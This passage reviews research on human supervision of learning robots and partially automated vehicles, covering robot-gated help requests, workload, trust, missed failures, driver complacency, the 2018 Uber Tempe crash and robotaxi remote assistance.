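Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) argue in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* that robots that ask for help when uncertain may keep asking about things they have mastered. With their method, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), the human watches and intervenes during the first one or two attempts. AIM then learns to predict when the human would have intervened, and the robot asks for help at those times.

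AIM does this by scoring the robot's proposed action in each situation. During training, the human's own actions have a target score of −1. The policy's actions have a target of +1 if they differ from the human's by more than a set amount. AIM also passes scores back to earlier steps, so the robot can call for help before it makes a mistake. As the policy comes to match the human, fewer actions have a target of +1 and the scores fall. Cai and colleagues report that calls become rarer as a result. However, AIM still has something like a preset rate, because it repeatedly adjusts the threshold for calling so that the scores for 5% of the robot's stored situations exceed it.

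In a driving simulator, robots that learned from experts were limited to 2,000 steps of expert attention. AIM's final policy succeeded in 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 61% for HG-DAgger. But the experts were trained neural networks, so the experiment provides no evidence about human supervisors' workload.

The simulated experts were also easier to predict than people would be. They intervened whenever the robot's action differed enough from their own, which is almost exactly what AIM learns to detect. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' training records, real people seemed to respond more to lost progress than to single bad actions, so AIM might be worse at predicting when a real supervisor would step in.

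### Three alert conditions with a legged robot

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tested learned help requests with 20 people and a real robot. Each person supervised Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, for three 10-minute sessions as it explored. They followed its progress on a map and could place a waypoint for it to walk to, after which it carried on by itself. As a secondary task, they checked photographs of objects the robot had detected and accepted or rejected the labels.

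The three sessions were in random order. One had no alerts. In another, the robot sent an alert if it had moved less than 4 centimetres for more than 12 seconds or had explored no new area for 10 seconds. In the third, a learned policy determined when to send an alert. Participants could ignore an alert or intervene without one, so the alerts supplemented human gating.

The researchers trained the alert policy on 134 simulated runs from their earlier comparison of novice and experienced operators. The policy used the robot's recent movement and a map of nearby obstacles. It also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a human would help. During training, a step earned 1 point if the robot explored new area and lost 1 if it didn't. An alert earned 6 to 11 points if the human's help led to progress, but lost 1 if the help achieved nothing or the robot made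 progress without help. These rewards favored alerts when the robot was stuck and a person could probably free it.

The alert policy had been learned before the sessions, but neither it nor the software that controlled the robot's exploration learned during them, so the robot's skill was fixed throughout the study.

| | No alerts | Threshold alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
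| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by a successful intervention | None | 47% | 63% |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

Learned alerts led to significantly lower workload and a significantly larger explored area than threshold alerts or no alerts. Nearly two thirds of the drop in workload (7.8 of 12.1 points) was already present with threshold alerts, but three quarters of the gain in area (82 of 109 square metres) came only with learned alerts. Alerts of either kind may therefore make the job feel easier, while their timing may matter more for how much the team explores. This interpretation is tentative because Jiang and colleagues don't report whether threshold alerts differed significantly from no alerts.

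The percentages in the table suggest that the learned policy helped by more than halving the number of unproductive alerts. It didn't increase the number of productive ones. Of the 17 threshold alerts in an average session, about eight led to a successful intervention and nine did not. With the learned policy, about seven did and four did not. Some of the rise in the success rate from 47% to 63% may also come from how the researchers counted successes. They counted an intervention as successful if the robot made progress before the next alert, so a robot that sent fewer alerts had more time to succeed.

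Participants said alerts were most useful while they were busy checking objects, and one said it was "great to have assistance while I was verifying objects". But Jiang and colleagues report no scores for the object task. If people checked the labels less carefully when the alerts changed, that could have affected both their workload and the area explored.

Trust did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.331). The researchers suggest that trust was slightly higher with threshold alerts because people could easily see why the robot had called, but a difference this small may be due to chance. With 20 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect, such as the increase in low trust after help requests in Mangalindan and Srivastava's model. The alerts clearly made the work feel easier without a comparable change in trust, so a researcher who measured only trust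 might have concluded that they made no difference.

### When the robot doesn't notice its own failure

A robot can ask for help only when its software detects trouble. LazyDAgger failed two trials with the real fabric-folding robot, both because the robot didn't ask for help when its action was far from what the human would have done. Its classifier had wrongly labeled the situation as safe.

In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), two real robots had 25 minutes to collect six pieces of rubbish, using plans from a language model. The robots collected nothing when fully autonomous, and sometimes one dropped an object and kept searching for it without detecting that it had fallen. When they could ask a person to take over, they collected an average of 1.6 pieces, compared with 2.7 when a person controlled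 them throughout, but this difference was not significant. The plans changed after people reported what they had done, but the robots' skill stayed the same.

The 12 participants were told not to intervene unless a robot asked for help, so a person who saw a robot drop something had to wait for it to detect the problem. Hasegawa and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine missed failures in detail. They found no significant difference in overall workload between the three conditions (p = 0.064), but the comparison is weak because everyone did the conditions in the same order and practised manual control for longer than the other conditions.

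Help requests can lower workload and still let more failures through. Suppose that a supervisor who watches continuously catches 90% of failures. A robot that calls for help detects 80% of its own, and its supervisor, busy with another task, notices 20% of the rest. Together they catch

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.84,

or 84%. To match the continuous watcher, the robot would have to detect 87.5% by itself. A supervisor could reasonably report a lower workload in this arrangement while more errors went uncorrected.

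With a learning robot, a missed error also affects training. ThriftyDAgger, like HG-DAgger, would leave it uncorrected, whereas SPARC would reinforce it.

### Losing track between calls

Even when the robot calls in time, the supervisor may have lost track of what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to the fan-out calculation for people supervising simulated drones, which were not learning. A drone may wait because the person is already helping another one, or because the person has lost situation awareness and no longer knows what is happening well enough to act.

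Including these delays cut the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%, mainly because of lost situation awareness. In a highly automated system where people stepped in only for exceptions, the cut was still 36%, which would reduce the earlier fan-out of 10 to about six robots. The exact figure would vary with the task, but these results suggest that a supervisor who waits for calls can serve far fewer robots than the simple formula implies.

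Losing situation awareness could make supervisors' corrections worse as well as slower. A supervisor who has just looked up from another task may steer the robot away from an obstacle without realising that it has also dropped its load. LazyDAgger's longer takeovers may help by giving people time to understand the situation, but Hoque and colleagues did not test this. They also assume that the robot can pause while it waits for the human, which is usually safe for a robot holding fabric but may not be for one balancing a tray.

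### How much manual control people have

Touchscreen controls can reduce workload without taking control away from the person. In *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators*, García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Bristol to operate a robot arm in Genoa. The arm, whose skill was fixed, had to wipe a surface along a wavy path and inside a rectangle, as a robot might do when testing for contamination at a nuclear plant. People steered with a joystick, steered with a finger on a touchscreen, or clicked once and let the arm replay a prepared movement.

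Switching from the joystick to the touchscreen lowered average NASA-TLX workload from 52 to 43, and replacing the steering with one click lowered it further to 31. The touchscreen also cut the median completion time from 5.38 minutes to 2.50 and improved coverage of the wavy path from 84.1% to 90.7%. Designers may want to check whether a robot's controls make each intervention harder than necessary before designing it to call for help less often.

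The evidence on trust is less clear. García Cárdenas and colleagues used a model to infer trust from task performance and bodily signals such as skin conductance, rather than asking for ratings after each condition. They state that one-click control gave the highest trust, but they also report trust estimates 0.06 higher for the joystick than for the touchscreen and 0.04 higher for one click, which would put the joystick slightly ahead. The interval for the one-click difference includes zero, so trust may not have differed between one click and the touchscreen.

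They also found that people with a higher mental load tended to have lower inferred trust. But both measures used bodily signals, so some of this relationship may come from how they calculated the scores. This makes it weaker evidence than a link between separate ratings of trust and workload.

### Workload can also be too low

One-click control had the lowest workload partly because people had so little to do. García Cárdenas and colleagues included it as a lower limit for comparison, not as a practical alternative, because the arm could replay its movement only in a situation known in advance. A real supervisor would also need to notice when the replay was going wrong. A low NASA-TLX score can result from a well-designed job or from underload, which means having too little to do to stay attentive. Someone who has stopped paying attention may truthfully report low demand and little effort.

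Serious disengagement is unlikely in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, given the larger area explored, but the sessions lasted only 10 minutes. The robot-gated runs in *ThriftyDAgger* were about as long. Complacency took about 20 minutes to appear in the 1993 experiment, so help requests might look just as good in a short session even if people would later stop paying attention. A better test would run for several hours and include late failures that the robot doesn't report.

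Too many calls can cause a different problem, alert fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or stop responding because so many alerts need no action. Jiang and colleagues cite research on alert fatigue in computer security centres but did not test for it. At the rates in their experiment, a supervisor would receive about 430 unproductive threshold alerts or 190 learned ones in an eight-hour shift, far more than any participant received.

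The problem could get worse as a robot learns. Suppose a system alerts the supervisor in 90% of situations where the robot needs help and in 10% of those where it doesn't. If the robot needs help in 20% of situations, about 69% of alerts are justified. Once it needs help in only 2%, about 16% of alerts are justified, even though the system is as accurate as before. A supervisor who has learned to ignore the other 84% may also ignore the justified ones. ThriftyDAgger's budget could make this worse, because the robot keeps requesting help at roughly the same rate however good it becomes, unless someone lowers the budget.

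## Observation of supervisors outside the laboratory

The experiments on help requests lasted minutes, and something usually went wrong within that time. Supervisors at work may go hours or weeks without a serious failure, and a mistake can damage equipment or kill someone. Researchers who observe such work usually have good records of what people did, but they seldom collect trust ratings and can rarely isolate what caused people to act as they did.

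### Search robots with and without an operator

In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by a US military research agency, one operator directs a group of robots through tunnels and caves to find objects such as ropes, helmets and mannequins. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, analysed 16 missions by one of the top teams, led by Australia's national research agency. The robots' skill did not change during the missions.

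Four of the missions were hour-long runs in natural caves. The logs show that operators steered robots by hand for a total of 8.65 minutes, or 3.6% of the time, mostly to send them to new areas. Because the operators steered so little, the researchers asked what the robots could do without operators.

The researchers ran the other 12 missions, each half an hour long, on a course in Brisbane. The missions were grouped in pairs and run by two expert operators, each with about 100 earlier runs. In the first mission of a pair, the operator could intervene at any time. In the second, on the same course, the operator only confirmed the objects that the robots reported. The researchers recorded the robots' movements, the objects found, emergency stops and NASA-TLX ratings, and they interviewed the operator after each mission. They did not track gaze or use a trust questionnaire.

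| Missions | Objects found with interventions (of 16) | Objects found without (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Total (of 96) | 90 | 79 |

(The published total for the robots alone is 81, which seems to include two objects that they found just after time ran out in mission 8.)

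Seven of the 11 extra objects came from missions 5 and 6, where the robots alone got stuck at a narrow gap. Without that pair, the totals would be 76 with an operator and 72 without. In three of the six pairs, the operator's interventions added nothing to the score. Most of the benefit of supervision therefore came at that gap, and a course without it might have produced almost a tie.

Operators steered by hand for an average of about two minutes per half-hour mission, or roughly 7% of the time (the paper gives both 7.6% and 1.25%). For 70% of the time, the robots were in a mode where they moved by themselves but followed the operator's priorities, such as which area to explore first. The intervention rate is therefore low if it counts only takeovers and high if it includes redirection.

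Operators were also slower at their other work when they could intervene, taking an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a newly reported object, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they couldn't. Switching between tasks may explain this, but the mission without intervention came second, on a course the operators had just seen, which probably made its reports easier to check.

Both operators rated mental, physical and temporal demand and effort higher when they could intervene. One found just watching less stressful but more frustrating. These ratings may understate the workload of someone supervising alone, because safety staff followed each robot with an emergency stop. One operator said, "I really don't concentrate too much on the safety aspects". The staff or operators dealt with two safety events in the missions with interventions and three in those without, too few to compare.

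### Learning to leave the robots alone

The operators said they intervened to save time, get robots through narrow gaps and send them to promising areas. One also attributed interventions to a bad mood after trouble with the robots, a cause that no robot could infer from its own performance.

Some interventions did harm. An operator recalled an earlier cave run, outside the Brisbane missions, in which the operators took over because they lacked confidence in the robots, and the robots rolled over and damaged their hardware. The link between distrust and harm is clear in this account, but it rests on the operator's memory.

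The operators said that over time they had moved from managing the robots closely to trusting them. Watching missions in which they couldn't intervene sped up this change. One operator had expected the robots to run short of time on the routes they chose, and was surprised when they covered the ground. He concluded that he should leave them alone "unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene".

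Robinson and colleagues did not test whether the operators then intervened less. The growing trust may have been well calibrated, since one operator said that the software had improved greatly over the previous six to 12 months. But some of it may have rested on incomplete information. An operator said that he had no direct way of knowing when a robot's motor failed, and found out only when he got round to checking that robot and saw that it hadn't moved.

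### A tutoring robot that learned in schools

In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) observed the supervisor of a robot that really learned. At two primary schools in Plymouth, England, a small humanoid robot sat across a touchscreen from a child aged 8 to 10. The child moved animals around the screen to find out what each one ate. The robot could encourage the child, repeat the rules or move an animal closer to its food.

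The robot used SPARC, which carries out each proposed action unless the supervisor stops it. A psychology PhD student supervised it from a tablet during 25 sessions, each with a different child. She didn't know how the learning program worked or what the researchers expected, though she later became a co-author. The researchers logged each suggestion she accepted or rejected and each action she started herself. She also kept a diary, but the researchers reported no questionnaire ratings of her trust or workload.

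The numbers of suggestions the supervisor accepted, suggestions she rejected and actions she started herself all stayed roughly constant across the sessions. The researchers had expected her to accept more suggestions and reject fewer as the robot learned. A straight-line trend across the sessions explained 2% of the variation in accepted suggestions, 9% in rejected ones and 0.1% in actions she started herself. With only 25 sessions, the analysis could have missed a modest trend.

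She described more change in her diary than appears in the logs. In the first three sessions, she rejected more suggestions than she wanted to because she was afraid of letting an inappropriate one through. From about session 12, she wrote that she was letting the robot carry out many of its suggestions. In session 13, however, she noticed that she had been "auto-skipping" good ones, and she later wrote that she still tended to reject even valid suggestions.

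She also reported that her workload fell, and by the later sessions she could type notes on a laptop while glancing at the tablet. The number of inputs hadn't fallen, but each one had probably become easier with practice, so counting interventions is a poor way to measure workload. Typing while supervising was also risky, because a bad suggestion that she missed would have counted as approved.

Senft and colleagues think the counts stayed steady mainly because the robot made suggestions too often for the supervisor to judge them all properly. Someone in that position may reject a suggestion just to be safe. The robot learned from her responses to its suggestions, so rejecting good ones may have taught it not to make them.

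The robot had learned something useful by the end, because when it worked unsupervised with 25 other children, they found more correct matches between animals and food than children with a passive robot did. Their test scores, however, did not improve more than those of the children with the passive robot. The researchers did not score the quality of the robot's suggestions in each session. The supervisor may have trusted an improving robot too little, or the robot's suggestions may have stopped improving early on. A study with several supervisors and independent ratings of each suggestion could distinguish between these explanations.

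### Drivers who get used to automation

Studies of drivers provide much longer records. Cars with partial automation steer and control their speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. These cars usually change through software updates rather than by learning during the drive, so their skill stays the same throughout a trip but may differ a month later.

*Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners and found that hands-free driving increased by 32% immediately after they turned on Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. The drivers also looked down and at the centre console more. Long hours of monotony can't explain such an immediate change.

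*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* used data from 290 occasions when drivers switched off Autopilot in non-critical situations. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on. According to *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*, 22% of glances down or towards the centre controls lasted over two seconds with Autopilot, compared with 4% in manual driving. These data show how drivers watch before a routine takeover, but not how well they intervene when the car is making a mistake.

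The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology observed ten people who drove a Volvo with partial automation for a month. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, at the end of the month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS corrected these figures by recoding the video after it found errors. It attributes the change to growing trust, but the article gives no trust ratings, and habit could have had the same effect.

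### Learning what the alerts allow

Drivers also adapt to the system that checks whether they are paying attention. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed 14 people new to partial automation who drove a Tesla for a month. The car monitored them by sensing turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected too little, it displayed a message, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip.

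| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that stopped at the first message, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel after an alert began | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |

Drivers triggered more first messages but let fewer alerts escalate. They did not get faster at putting a hand on the wheel, but those who let go again after an alert did so about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1. Around first-message alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share of time looking off the road rose by 9 points.

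The drivers seem to have learned how inattentive they could be without triggering an alert, which is different from learning when the car needed help. Similarly, if a robot pauses unless its supervisor regularly touches the controls, the supervisor might learn to touch them on time without looking at the robot.

The evidence has important gaps. Mueller and colleagues coded gaze and hand position only from ten seconds before an alert to ten seconds after it, so they couldn't measure inattention at other times. Drivers already had a hand on the wheel before 52% of the first-message alerts, so many alerts reflected a light grip and not necessarily a distracted driver. One person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The cars ran 12 software versions during the study, and the researchers did not examine whether these affected drivers' behaviour. They report no ratings of trust or workload.

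### The crash in Tempe

Test drivers supervise cars that are still under development, which makes their job more like that of someone watching a robot in training. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car that had been driving itself for about 19 minutes killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had video of the operator, her phone records and data from the car.

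| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The car detects the pedestrian but does not correctly predict her path |
| 1.2 seconds | The car determines that a collision is imminent, and its design relies on the operator to take over |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator starts to steer |

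At its speed of about 40 to 45 miles per hour, the car would travel nearly 100 metres while its operator looked down for five seconds. The investigators found that an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to detect and avoid the pedestrian, according to SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had stopped putting a second operator in the car. It could review video of the operators, but rarely did.

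In *Death By Uber 4*, the consultant Marc Green objects to the emphasis on the operator. He argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine completions of the test route. The 1993 complacency experiment supports part of this argument, but the operator chose to stream a show, which is more than letting her mind wander. The video shows her looking away for long periods throughout the trip, so a company that regularly checked such footage would have had a good chance of noticing this kind of behaviour before a crash.

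Nobody had measured the operator's trust in the car, so the label "complacency" is an inference from her behaviour, which boredom or the appeal of the show could also explain. We also cannot tell from one fatal crash how often test drivers look away. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

### Remote staff for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies now use remote staff to help cars that have nobody at the wheel. This help is largely robot-gated, meaning that a car contacts a remote worker when it can't work out how to proceed. In most cases the worker answers a question or suggests a path rather than taking over, and the car's software decides whether to follow the advice.

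Some companies let their staff move a car remotely. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some Waymo staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour, though Waymo says they have done so only in training. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

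According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per worker, far more than the three or four robots that participants supervised in most experiments. However, the workers respond to requests and not every car is on the road at once, so the ratio doesn't show that one person can watch 43 cars.

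Waymo's figures also put a rough limit on how much attention each ride can receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide

70 × 24 × 7 = 11,760 hours of work a week.

This averages about 1.8 minutes per ride across 400,000 weekly rides, including any time the workers spend waiting. The average does not show whether most rides need no help and a few need a lot, or whether many need a few seconds each.

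The intervention rate would help to settle this, but all seven companies that Markey's office asked for it refused to disclose it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes only that the frequency "varies" for Aurora's driverless trucks. May Mobility argues that its rate changes continually as its technology improves, so past figures could mislead. But a record of those changes could show how quickly people's interventions decline as a machine improves.

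Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, day or night, with breaks away from their desks and limits on personal devices. Interiano gives no figures on whether they respond more slowly or make more mistakes late in a shift. Aurora also records their sessions and uses the recordings to improve its product, but it is unclear from the letter whether the workers' advice becomes training data for the driving software.

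A car may follow incorrect remote advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The companies had assured Markey that their software would reject unsafe advice. The senator's report suggests that a slow connection or an unlicensed worker may have been to blame, but it offers no evidence for either.

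The companies that reported one-way delays gave averages ranging from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. A remote worker who has just switched to an unfamiliar scene probably needs several seconds to understand it, so for a stopped car, poor situation awareness may be a bigger problem than the connection delay. If a company trained its software on workers' advice without checking it, one worker's misreading of a scene could affect every car in the fleet.
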